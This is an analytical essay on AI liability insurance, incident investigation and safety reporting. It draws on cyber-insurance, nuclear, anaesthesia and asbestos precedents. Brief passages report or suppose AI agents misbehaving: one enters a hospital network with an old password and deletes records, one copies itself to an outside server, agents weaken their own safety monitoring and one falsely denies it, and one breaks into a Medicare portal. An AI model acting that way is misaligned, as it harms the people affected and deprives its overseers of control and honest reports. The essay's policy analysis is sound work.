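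Giving up the increase looks best in the table, but it costs the insurer money because the expected loss has still risen by $5 million a year. An insurer that covered five developers could charge each of them an extra $1 million a year, so the other four would pay for a fault they did not have. They might accept that in return for the same protection. The promise should lapse if the developer misses an agreed date for fixing the fault, because otherwise it could report a problem every month and never fix one.

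The promise would also have to rule out new exclusions and any use of the report to contest cover, or the developer would still have reason to fear reporting. It also binds only one insurer. Other insurers will ask about past incidents on their application forms, so the developer might no longer be able to change insurers without paying more. A mutual or pool that covered every developer would avoid this problem.

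Penalties for hiding incidents work only if somebody finds the incidents, and they can make concealment last longer. A developer that hid an incident in March may not want to report another in June, since the investigation could uncover the first. An insurer could offer a short amnesty at each renewal for reporting old incidents, but if the amnesty were too predictable, the developer might wait for it instead of reporting at once. A fine is a better penalty than voiding the developer's cover, because voiding it would take compensation away from victims.

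Staff are often the first to know about a near miss, but they have many reasons not to report it. In October 2026 three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Many employees also own company shares, which could lose value if an incident became public.

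California's S.B. 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not list insurers among the recipients. An insurance policy could require the developer to promise not to punish anyone for contacting the insurer, and to release staff from confidentiality agreements that would prevent them from doing so. The insurer would need its own technical staff to judge the reports, and it would have to keep the sender's name from the developer. If the team is small, the details of the incident might still identify the sender.

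Comparing the two lists can also show whether a remedy is working. If the insurer had heard about 10 of the 25 incidents on the outside list before it changed its terms, and a year later it hears about 20 out of 25, developers have probably become more willing to report. A rise in the number of reports alone wouldn't show this, because there could simply have been more incidents.

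## Investigating an incident under lawyers' and insurers' control

Developers who notify their insurer of an incident seldom say what caused it. Someone then has to find the cause, and several ordinary policy terms affect who investigates and what they write down.

### What the policy lets the insurer decide

An insurer with a duty to defend must hire and pay lawyers for any lawsuit the policy might cover, even a weak one, and in return it usually gets the right to run the defence. Large companies often have policies that only reimburse legal costs, so they pick their own lawyers with the insurer's approval. A frontier developer with a $10 million deductible would probably also control the early legal work, since it would be paying for it.

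The policyholder has a duty to cooperate, so it must hand over records, make its staff available and help to prepare the defence. A developer that refused could lose its cover, though in most American states the insurer would have to show that the refusal had harmed it.

Many policies also forbid the policyholder to admit liability or promise compensation without the insurer's consent. A developer could announce "our agent deleted the records at 02:14" as a statement of fact, but adding "we should have cancelled the agent's password in March" would come close to admitting fault, even though other developers would learn more from it.

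Insurers keep lists, called panels, of approved law firms and investigators. A policyholder that wants to use someone else normally has to arrange this when it buys the policy, and may have to pay the difference in fees.

Finally, under a general liability policy, the insurer can usually settle without the policyholder's agreement. Professional policies often require that agreement, but some include a "hammer clause", which limits the insurer's payment to what a settlement would have cost if the policyholder rejects it.

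After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's insurers settled about 250 claims. They later settled another group of claims, including one for a five-year-old child for $1,095,000. The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island settlements total $3.3 million* quotes a statement that the later settlements were "an economic decision" by the insurers and not an admission of liability. Because the insurers settled, no court decided whether the accident had caused the injuries in those claims.

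None of these terms lets the insurer dictate what an investigator writes. The lawyers have more influence over that, and they do not simply follow the insurer's orders. A defence lawyer represents the developer, and in many states the insurer as well, but may not help the insurer in ways that harm the developer. If the insurer reserves the right to refuse the claim, California law can entitle the developer to an independent lawyer paid by the insurer. That lawyer does not have to give the insurer privileged material about the coverage dispute.

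### What 69 interviews found about cyberattacks

Daniel Woods, Rainer Böhme, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Schwarcz interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022 to study how this division of power works after cyberattacks. The interviewees included 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators and 16 people from the insurance industry. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) describes the market and the lawyers' methods, while *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) concentrates on the law.

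The researchers also compared the panels of 24 insurers in 2020 and 2022. They condensed their first 29 interviews into 12 statements about the market and invited practitioners to challenge the statements in an online workshop, which 61 people watched. They dropped one statement, that companies often replace investigators halfway through an investigation, after several participants said this was rare. The other 40 interviews, 23 of them with lawyers, dealt mainly with legal advice. The lawyers would not join a public workshop, so the researchers sent them a written summary to correct.

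An American company that suspects an attack usually calls its insurer's hotline, which a law firm tends to answer. The firm recommends an investigator from the insurer's panel and often hires them on the company's behalf. A few law firms dominate this work. One had a relationship with about 80 percent of the insurers, and four together held 38 percent of the panel places for law firms. An investigator who annoys one of these firms can lose a lot of business.

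All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage a written report, and about half told investigators not to write one as standard practice. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases. Lawyers closely edited the reports they did request. Another investigator recalled arguing for two or three days over whether a report could call a server vulnerable. Lawyers often kept recommendations out because a company that ignored one would look negligent if it was attacked again.

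Lawyers were more willing to have a report written when the company's security had been good. The written record therefore leaves out many of the failures that other companies could learn most from.

Insurers almost never receive written findings. One of the largest American cyber insurers saw a report in fewer than 5 percent of claims. Lawyers brief insurers by phone or show them slides that the insurers may not copy or photograph. One insurer compared these calls to a game of telephone, with facts getting confused as they passed from investigator to client to lawyer. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020, one underwriter rebuilt the company's pricing model from personal understanding and "not from real data".

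Some lawyers admitted that they also held documents back because an insurer might use them to refuse a claim or raise the premium. Schwarcz and colleagues question whether this is ethical when the lawyer represents both the insurer and the policyholder. Lawyers who depend on insurers for work face pressure to share information with them. One said insurers had approached him privately for information when he was on their panel.

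Insurers could use their contracts to demand more information. One foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it saw the investigator's report, and the company handed it over. Another insurer drafted a policy that would require every investigator's report, but had not begun to push it. Most insurers accept the lawyers' terms because they would also have to pay if the report helped someone win a lawsuit. Insisting on the report could also lose them customers, and some would not know how to use a technical report. One insurer held reviews after paying claims, when customers had less to fear, but still learned little.

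The companies also lose information. Without a report, technical staff cannot easily check a year later whether they fixed everything, or show managers that an outside expert recommended a costly improvement. Some lawyers replied that spoken advice is enough, and that investigators' recommendations are often generic or meant to sell further services. Workshop participants also defended the panels because they give a small company in a crisis help from firms that have already agreed prices and worked together, which may matter more to it than a perfect report.

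### Why lawyers prefer not to have a report

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Two protections limit discovery. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, including those with an expert who helps the lawyer give it. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its advisers prepare because they expect litigation. Neither covers the underlying facts, and a report usually loses protection if the company would have wanted much the same report even without a lawsuit.

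The ruling that most worried the lawyers concerned Capital One, an American bank. In 2019 the bank discovered that someone had stolen the personal data of 100 million customers. Its law firm directed an investigation by the security company Mandiant, which sent its report to the lawyers first. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it. The court concluded that the report served a business purpose, because Mandiant already had a contract with the bank and the bank had shared the report with its board and dozens of technical employees.

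Other courts have reached different results on similar facts. The table draws on Schwarcz and colleagues' account of the rulings, which ends in 2021.

| Company and year of ruling | How the investigation worked | Did the court protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Target, 2015 | One team worked for the lawyers while another did the investigation that payment card companies required | Yes, the lawyers' part |
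| Premera, 2017 | Mandiant was already working for the company when it found the breach, and lawyers then took over supervision | No |
| Capital One, 2020 | An existing contractor worked under lawyers, and many staff saw the report | No |
| Clark Hill, 2021 | The report included security advice and went to technical staff and the FBI | No |
| Rutter's, 2021 | Investigators worked alongside technical staff and sent them the report directly | No |
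| Marriott, 2021 | An existing contractor, IBM, signed a new agreement to help the lawyers | Yes |

Many of the features that make a report lose its legal protection also make it useful for preventing another attack. Engineers need to see the report, and it needs to include recommended repairs. Investigators who already know the company's systems can also work faster. One lawyer said that about 75 percent of his cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that fewer than 25 percent now do.

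A company can also lawfully choose not to write a report. If it expects a lawsuit, it must preserve the relevant documents it already has, but it generally does not have to create new ones for its opponents. An AI developer would therefore have to keep the logs of an agent that caused harm. Working out from those logs why the agent acted as it did could take experts weeks, and they might never write down their conclusions.

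Safety tests from before an accident are harder to keep confidential. Premera could not withhold its technology audits from 2013 and 2014, because the court considered them a normal part of running the business. A court would probably treat most of a developer's pre-release tests the same way. Most interviewees thought that companies still found security testing worthwhile, although one lawyer had told a team to leave a terrible assessment in draft.

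### Sharing the report with the insurer

A company can lose attorney-client privilege by showing a document to an outsider, but it normally loses work-product protection only by giving the document to an opponent or making it easier for an opponent to get. Under the "common interest" exception, people on the same side of a legal dispute can share privileged material without losing the protection.

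Courts generally apply this exception when a policyholder tells its liability insurer about the defence of a claim. But Schwarcz and colleagues found no ruling that settled whether it covers a cyber insurer while a company is still responding to an attack and nobody has sued. Several lawyers thought it would, but did not want to risk a client's case to find out. Because lawyers rarely share reports, courts have had few chances to decide.

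A frontier developer facing a lawsuit could share an incident report with its liability insurer more safely than a hacked company can with its cyber insurer. The developer's position would be less certain after a near miss, with no lawsuit to defend. The insurer would most want to read the report when it was thinking of refusing the claim, but sharing it then would also be risky because the insurer might count as an opponent.

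### How far the comparison carries

Interviews can show that a practice exists and how people justify it, but not how common it is across the market. The researchers did not measure whether lawyers' involvement delayed repairs or led to more attacks. They did not record how many people declined to take part, and the people they interviewed had reasons to defend their own profession. They did reach about 70 percent of the law firms, and 65 percent of the investigation firms, that appeared on more than two panels. Woods, one of the researchers, worked for Coalition, a cyber insurer, when *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022) set out the group's early findings.

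The practice seems to be less common where lawsuits matter less. Woods told The Stack that data breach litigation is less important in Britain and that the extreme American approach is much rarer there, although some lawyers are trying to import it. This is one researcher's impression, but it fits the explanation that people avoid writing reports because they fear discovery.

Most cyberattacks in the United States never lead to a lawsuit, so Schwarcz and colleagues think lawyers overrate the benefit of secrecy. They suspect that specialist firms stress it partly to keep control of the work. A developer's lawyers would have a stronger case for secrecy after an AI accident that killed people, because lawsuits would be almost certain. The developer would also be defending its own product, whereas a hacked company is partly a victim.

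However, a frontier developer might find it harder to do without a written analysis. Its engineers would probably understand the model better than any outside investigator, and they would need a detailed account of the failure to fix the model. Lawyers could restrict who saw that account, but they would struggle to keep a large engineering team from writing anything down.

### The Three Mile Island settlement

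A settlement can stop evidence from coming out even after a trial has begun. General Public Utilities, the owner of Three Mile Island, sued the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, in March 1980, blaming it for the accident. The trial began on 1 November 1982 and the companies settled on 24 January 1983, according to *Legal History of Three Mile Island*, a chronology by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert.

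GPU received a small fraction of what it had sought. Babcock & Wilcox agreed to rebates of up to $37 million on equipment and services over ten years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983). The newspaper put the claim at $4 billion, which would make the rebates less than 1 percent of it. The campaign group says GPU originally sought $500 million.

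Trout writes that the trial had begun to reveal damaging information about the operator's practices and the manufacturer's quality control, and that other nuclear plant owners pressed for a settlement to avoid more bad publicity. His source is a Washington Post opinion article from the following month. GPU may also have accepted a low settlement because its case was going badly.

The testimony that witnesses gave before the settlement remained on record. The campaign group says that the NRC at first refused to review the trial record, but the agency published its *Report of the Review of the Babcock and Wilcox* (1983) that March. The NRC wanted to find out whether the trial had produced anything that significantly changed its understanding of the accident. The settlement still deprived the public of any later testimony and of a judgment on who was at fault.

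A shared reputation was reason enough for plant owners to want the trial over. These accounts contain no evidence that an insurer arranged the settlement. Members of an AI developers' mutual would also share the cost of each claim, so they might press even harder to end a trial. If the mutual controlled settlement, it could end the case itself.

Safety documents can also stay secret after a lawsuit ends. Public Citizen's *Public Interest Groups Reach Settlement to Unseal Court Documents on Nuclear Generator* (1996) reports that campaigners had to negotiate the release of safety documents from lawsuits that American utilities had brought against Westinghouse over faulty steam generators.

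### One incident under two procedures

Suppose a developer uses an AI agent to maintain its cloud systems. The agent finds an old password, enters a hospital group's network and deletes laboratory records. Laboratories at three hospitals close for two days, and delayed treatment harms some patients. The cause is an automatic approval tool that gave the agent more access each time it requested more. Four other developers use the same tool.

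The table compares the investigation under current American practice with the investigation under a procedure that legally protects a written report but requires the developer to produce and share it.

| Stage | Run for legal defence | Run with a protected factual report |
|---|---|---|
| First day | A law firm from the insurer's panel hires an investigator who has never worked with the developer | The developer stops the agent and sends copies of the logs, permissions and exact model version to an independent custodian |
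| First two weeks | Engineers answer questions on calls with lawyers and leave before anyone discusses the cause | The investigator questions the engineers directly and reruns the agent in a copy of the system |
| Third week | The investigator tells the lawyers about the approval tool by phone | The investigator writes a factual account, with a separate analysis of the cause and repairs |
| Fourth week | Engineers hear that they should "review access", and the insurer hears that the problem is fixed | Engineers and the insurer receive both parts, and the hospitals and patients receive the factual account |
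| Renewal | The insurer raises the premium without knowing what failed | The insurer requires all five developers to replace the tool |
| Lawsuit | Victims obtain the logs and pay an expert to work out the cause | Victims use the logs and factual account, but not the investigator's analysis |

Under the first procedure, nobody lies or destroys evidence, and the victims may still win in court. But the other four developers keep using a tool that has already caused one accident.

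Whether an insurer would choose the second procedure without legal protection for the report may depend on the size of the claim. Suppose that replacing the tool would save an insurer of all five developers $18 million a year, like the safety test in the earlier example, but that the written report would raise the victims' chance of winning by ten percentage points. On a $100 million claim, the report would add $10 million to the insurer's expected cost, which the savings would cover in about seven months. On a $2 billion claim, it would add $200 million, which would take about 11 years to recover.

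The insurer would therefore have good reason to want a report after a modest accident, but not after a catastrophe. Woods and colleagues suggest that cyber insurers start by asking for written reports on minor incidents that are unlikely to reach court. An AI insurer could do the same without a new law, and would learn something from near misses. Getting written reports on large accidents would probably require a change in the law.

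### Protecting the report and sharing the evidence

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new legal privilege for the response to a cyberattack. It would apply whether or not a lawyer was involved, and would cover messages among a company's technical staff. The company could share its findings with insurers, business partners and regulators without losing the privilege. A related rule would stop opponents in court from using repairs made after the attack as proof of earlier carelessness. American courts already apply a similar rule when a company repairs a dangerous product.

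In return, companies would have to disclose specified evidence. Lawmakers could extend existing federal reporting duties to every severe attack, but companies would still choose what to record, and nobody could recover data they hadn't recorded. The researchers' more ambitious option is to collect evidence separately from the company's response to the attack. Payment card companies already require a certified investigator after some breaches. Approved software could similarly preserve logs and disk copies, which victims' lawyers would receive during a lawsuit.

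The new privilege would deny victims some evidence, such as the Mandiant report that Capital One's customers obtained. But lawyers responded to the ruling that gave customers that report by having fewer reports written, so many later victims had none to obtain. A right to raw evidence could be more useful to such victims, provided they could afford an expert to interpret it. The researchers recognise that some could not, and suggest software that turns the evidence into a basic report.

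The loss of internal messages is harder to justify, because engineers write them with or without a privilege. If an engineer wrote after the hospital incident that "we all knew the approval tool was dangerous", the victims might never see it. They could still obtain a warning from before the incident, since the privilege would cover only the response to it. Schwarcz and colleagues rejected earlier proposals to protect security work done before an attack, partly because that would hide evidence of whether the company had taken reasonable care.

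That line between before and after would be hard to draw for AI agents, which may cause several small incidents before a large one. Suppose the approval tool causes a near miss in January and the hospital incident in June. The January investigation is a response to the first event but also a warning about the second. If it stayed privileged in June, the developer could hide the best evidence of what it had known. An AI version of the privilege should therefore end when the same unrepaired fault causes later harm, which would also give the developer a reason to repair the fault quickly.

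The evidence duty would need to cover more than copying logs. To test an explanation of the agent's behaviour, the victims' expert might have to run the same model with the same instructions and tools. A developer would not want to hand over the weights of a frontier model, so a court could let the expert work on the developer's computers under supervision. The custodian would have to save the model version at once, because the developer might otherwise replace it within weeks.

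Nobody has tested whether this bargain would make investigators more candid. Schwarcz and colleagues (2022) also acknowledged that new privileges could make it harder to sue companies, and that it was unclear how much such lawsuits had improved security. If lawmakers protected the reports first and added the duty to share evidence later, victims would be worse off than they are now, so both should take effect on the same day.

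## Passing safety information to other insurers, regulators and the public

Even a fully protected incident report might reach only the developer's own insurer. Other developers may use the same faulty tool, and their insurers, regulators and the public may not hear about the fault until the tool fails again.

An insurer has several reasons not to share safety information. If it knows which safeguards failed, it can price cover more accurately than a competitor, and it loses that advantage by publishing. Its customers expect secrecy, and a developer that showed an insurer its failed tests would probably leave if the results appeared in the press. Publicity can also bring claims from people who hadn't known what harmed them.

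Suppose five developers use a tool with a flaw that raises each developer's yearly chance of a $1 billion payout by half a percentage point. The flaw has already caused some minor injuries, and the victims would win $30 million from the developers' insurers if they learned the cause.

- An insurer of one developer saves $5 million a year by getting that developer to replace the tool. Warning the other four saves it nothing and helps its competitors.
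- An insurer of all five saves $25 million a year by warning them privately. A public warning would save the same amount but also cost it the $30 million.

A single insurer for the whole industry would therefore have good reason to warn the other developers, but not to tell the victims.

Insurers also have reasons to share safety information. Suppose each of five insurers covers one developer and hears of four serious incidents in a year. An insurer using only its own four incidents can be 95 percent confident that the underlying rate is between about one and ten a year. If all five pool their 20 incidents, and the developers are alike, the range narrows to 2.4 to 6.2 a year for each developer. Insurers may also gain from publishing what they learn when a professional body can turn it into a standard that the insurers' customers will follow.

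American insurers have long pooled claims records for ordinary risks, with a partial exemption from antitrust law since 1945. Doctors' insurers also share a database, which *High and low-risk specialties experience with the U.S. medical malpractice system* used to study claims closed between 1985 and 2008. Cyber insurers were slower. In 2021, more than 20 years after the first cyber policies, seven of them founded CyberAcuView to combine their data.

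### Anaesthesiologists and the closed claims

In the early 1980s, anaesthesiologists were 3 percent of insured American doctors but accounted for 11 percent of the money that insurers paid for injuries to patients, and their premiums rose sharply. In 1984 their professional society decided to find out what was going wrong by studying closed claims, which are claims that insurers have already paid or otherwise settled.

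Most insurers hesitated to share claims with the American Society of Anesthesiologists' Closed Claims Project, citing patients' privacy. St. Paul Fire & Marine, which had lost heavily on anaesthesia and wanted to know why, was the first to agree, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Anesthesiologists Now Offer Model of How to Improve Safety, Lower Premiums* (Hallinan, 2005). Others followed, and by 1999 the project had more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers, its director reported in *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999).

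Volunteer anaesthesiologists read the files at the insurers' offices and filled in a standard form. The database left out the names of doctors, patients, hospitals and insurers, so nobody could trace an entry back to its file. The society paid for the work.

In the files, the reviewers found dangers too rare for any one hospital to notice. The first 900 claims included 14 healthy patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped under spinal anaesthesia. Staff responded in the usual way, but six patients died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage. The reviewers recommended giving adrenaline earlier.

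Breathing problems caused far more of the deaths and brain injuries. In some cases, the doctor had put the breathing tube into the oesophagus instead of the windpipe and noticed too late. A pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath, could give an earlier warning. In *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (Tinker, Dull and colleagues, 1989), reviewers thought better monitoring could have prevented some of the accidents, and these had cost 11 times as much as the others. The reviewers judged that the two devices together might have prevented 93 percent of these preventable accidents.

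The society made both devices part of its standards, and insurers rewarded doctors who used them. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin 1990) reports that a state-controlled insurer in Massachusetts agreed in 1987 to give discounts of 15 to 20 percent. A 20 percent discount on the 1988 premium of $20,210 was worth about $4,000 a year. The two devices cost about $10,000, so a doctor who bought both would have recovered the cost in about two and a half years. A Louisiana insurer required oximeters.

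Between the 1970s and the early 1990s, the share of anaesthesia claims that involved death or brain damage fell from 56 to 31 percent. Anaesthesiologists paid an average premium of $18,112 in 1985, which Medical Economics put at 59 percent more than they paid 20 years later, adjusted for inflation. Hallinan cites studies showing that deaths from anaesthesia fell from one in 5,000 cases to one in 200,000 or 300,000 over about two decades.

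The closed claims cannot show how much of this the monitors caused. Cheney points out that the share of severe claims would also have fallen if more patients had sued over minor injuries. He thinks the society might have adopted the standards even without the claims, though they were the only substantial national evidence for the standards at the time. The Massachusetts insurer had received six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen, then none between January 1988 and March 1989. Patients often take a year or more to make a claim, so monitors introduced in 1987 can hardly explain all of this sudden drop.

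Still, this is probably the best example of insurers' private records leading to safer practice. The insurers risked little by sharing the files because the claims were closed and the records were anonymous. Some insurers now publish their own studies. The Doctors Company's *Anesthesiology Closed Claims Study* covers 1,227 claims from 2007 to 2018.

A similar project could work for the routine losses of the many businesses that use AI agents. It would be harder for frontier developers, because there are only five of them and an expert could often guess which one an anonymous file described. Settling one claim might also not end the litigation, because the same flaw could have injured other people who had not yet sued. Anaesthesia claims took about five years to enter the database, and a frontier model would be long out of date by then.

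### Metropolitan Life and asbestos

The Metropolitan Life Insurance Company (MetLife) had more reason than most insurers to publicise dangers at work. In 1930 it insured more than a fifth of the working population of the United States and Canada, so it lost money when workers died young. By 1944 it had distributed more than 1.275 billion health pamphlets. But a California judge who reviewed its publications many years later found none that warned workers about asbestos.

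The judge's findings are in the Alameda County Superior Court's *Order re Met Life's Motion for Judgment*, a proposed decision from March 2008 to which the parties could still object. Henry Plooy worked at a Johns-Manville asbestos plant from 1959 to 1963 and developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, more than 40 years later. He sued MetLife for helping his employer hide the danger.

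Representatives of the asbestos industry asked MetLife in 1929 whether asbestos dust was harmful, according to *Effects of the Inhalation of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs*, the study by Lanza, McConnell and Fehnel that MetLife eventually published. Its researchers examined 126 workers at five plants. They diagnosed 67 with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and classed another 39 as doubtful. In March 1931, Anthony Lanza of MetLife sent the results to Johns-Manville and promised not to publicise them unless the companies agreed.

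Johns-Manville saw the proofs in late 1934. It had been telling New Jersey legislators, who were considering compensation for asbestosis, that the disease was quite different from silicosis, which comes from breathing silica dust. The company wanted the study to say that asbestosis seemed milder than silicosis. Its lawyer also objected to a passage suggesting that asbestos might cause disease more readily than silica. The version published in a federal government journal in January 1935 included both changes. The judge found that Johns-Manville had offered no scientific reason for them.

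A second study found considerable asbestosis among Canadian miners and mill workers, but MetLife never published it. Lanza later wrote that asbestosis did not come from mining.

In the 1940s, a laboratory funded by Johns-Manville and other companies found lung tumours in 8 of 11 mice that had breathed long asbestos fibres. The scientist in charge, Leroy Gardner, wanted to repeat the experiment with better controls, but he died in 1946. Johns-Manville wanted the cancer findings left out of his report, and the judge concluded that Lanza had helped to remove them. Other scientists then cited the published version as evidence that asbestos did not cause cancer.

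The judge proposed that MetLife pay Plooy about $8 million and his wife $3 million. He rejected a separate negligence claim because MetLife's work for Johns-Manville had ended before Plooy started there. MetLife denied that its conduct had caused the illness. *MetLife and its corporate allies* (2013) accuses the company of manipulating science and law more widely, but its co-author David Egilman had testified in Plooy's case, so the paper isn't independent support.

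MetLife sold Johns-Manville group life and health insurance, not liability insurance, so it would not have had to pay workers who sued the company. The wish to please industrial customers seems to have been enough reason for it to conceal safety information. An AI liability insurer would also want to please its customers, and would have a second reason to conceal such information because it would be paying the claims.

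Lanza's promise of 1931 let the companies veto the research before anyone could act on it. An AI insurer could avoid this by having the developer agree, before any examination began, that the insurer could report a serious danger to a regulator after a fixed period, such as 30 days. But developers would prefer insurers that didn't ask for this right, so a law would probably have to require it.

### The data bank for malpractice payments

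American malpractice insurers have had to report their payments since September 1990, when the National Practitioner Data Bank opened. Congress created it to stop doctors with bad records from starting afresh in another state. Anyone who pays a written malpractice claim on a doctor's behalf must report the payment within 30 days, however small it is. Hospitals must check the data bank before they let a doctor practise there, and every two years afterwards. Neither patients nor malpractice insurers can look up a doctor by name, although the insurers supply much of the data.

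The duty to report has well-known gaps. If a patient drops the doctor from a lawsuit before settling with the hospital, nobody has to report the doctor. Critics call this the "corporate shield". The doctor must still be reported if the settlement itself requires the patient to drop the doctor, but outsiders can struggle to tell what the two sides agreed. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled that doctors who pay a claim with their own money do not have to report it.

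Doctors and insurers can also respond to a reporting duty by fighting claims they would once have paid. Teresa Waters and colleagues (2003) found in *Impact of the National Practitioner Data Bank on Resolution of Malpractice Claims* that doctors and insurers became less likely to settle after the data bank opened, especially for payments under $50,000. Some of those claims were weak, so this wasn't all bad for justice, but it meant that the duty to report payments also changed which ones were made.

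A similar duty for AI insurers would have similar gaps if it depended on who paid and whom the settlement named. A cloud provider or business customer could settle a claim over a developer's model, or the developer could pay from its own funds. The duty should therefore depend on the incident and the model involved, whoever pays. It should also cover incidents that led to no payment, since these include every near miss.

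### INPO's reports and the Critical Mass case

The nuclear industry shares safety information widely but keeps much of it from the public. INPO, the industry body that inspects American plants, writes reports on accidents and near misses, based partly on candid interviews with staff. It sends the reports to plant operators, and in the 1980s it gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the agency did not release them.

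In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled seven to four, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, that the agency could keep them secret. The court held that commercial information a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company would not normally release it to the public. The majority reasoned that companies would otherwise stop volunteering it.

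Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, wrote for the four dissenters. She objected that courts would no longer check whether a company's habit of secrecy was reasonable.

The ruling let INPO keep warning operators and the regulator without helping people who might sue. But the public therefore has to trust INPO and the regulator to act on the warnings, and at Davis-Besse the whole industry failed to act on lessons from other plants.

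The same rule would probably protect reports that AI developers volunteered to a federal agency, but it would not stop a victim's lawyer from demanding the developer's own copy in a lawsuit. *Critical Mass* would therefore reassure a developer worried about lawsuits less than one worried about journalists.

### What frontier developers have to report

AI developers now have some compulsory reporting too. The table shows the main rules in early December 2026.

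| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The state | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | In force since August 2025 |

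In California, a developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Most large developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" leaves out most near misses. The theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is when, outside a test designed to provoke this, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The earlier example, in which an agent copied itself to a rented server and hurt nobody, would count only if the agent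 had also deceived its developer in this way. Under the EU code, a model copying its own weights to an outside server counts as a cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents to include near misses, but notes that no definition was generally accepted by July 2025. The definition matters to insurers because a law that covers only deaths and disasters may produce no reports for years, leaving them with almost no evidence of whether the danger was growing.

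For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million (3 percent of revenue), while California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

Insurers and the public see little of what developers report to governments. California exempts the reports from its public records law, though from 2027 its emergency office must publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information. The EU's confidentiality rules restrict what the AI Office can release. New York's arrangement is more promising for insurance, because the department that will receive the reports also supervises insurers. The department could ask an insurer why an incident had not changed a developer's premium.

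An insurer could get the reports more directly by requiring the developer to send it a copy of anything it reports to a regulator, on the same day. The developer would already have written the report, so this would take little extra work. But under the American laws, the insurer still wouldn't learn about most near misses.

### What OpenAI chose to publish

OpenAI has disclosed many incidents that fall short of a catastrophe. By 16 October 2026 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later it described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the company had no satisfying explanation.

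After reading about the monitoring failures in such accounts, an insurer could ask every developer whether its agents can change the systems that monitor them. Other developers could check the same thing without waiting for a law or a lawsuit.

But OpenAI published the accounts late. Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June, so an insurer renewing a policy in July would have missed many of them unless OpenAI had told it separately. Outsiders do not know how many incidents OpenAI left out, so they cannot work out how often its agents misbehave. They also cannot compare OpenAI with a developer that publishes nothing. An insurer that charged by the number of published incidents would penalise OpenAI for publishing them.

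When an AI company decides whom to tell about an incident and when, the government can find out months later. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

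Some of that delay may have come before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. A legal deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident does not speed up discovery, so developers also need to monitor their agents well. Even a prompt report to California or the EU might not have reached Australia. A reporting law should require developers to tell both their own regulator and the organisation whose systems a model entered.

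Public incident lists fill some of the gaps. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Some were recent, but others came from older press reports that the database's editors had only just worked through, so an insurer that assumed all 148 happened in those three months would miscalculate the incident rate.

### Three ways to share incident data

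The oldest likely model for sharing safety information comes from aviation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood how low they could fly. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

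The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before anyone else sees a report. The FAA will generally not fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

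CSIS proposes a similar AI database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets standards but does not regulate AI companies. On one track, which would need no new law, companies would voluntarily report routine incidents in return for confidentiality and some protection from enforcement. On the other, Congress would require companies to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, and would protect those reports from public records requests and from use in lawsuits.

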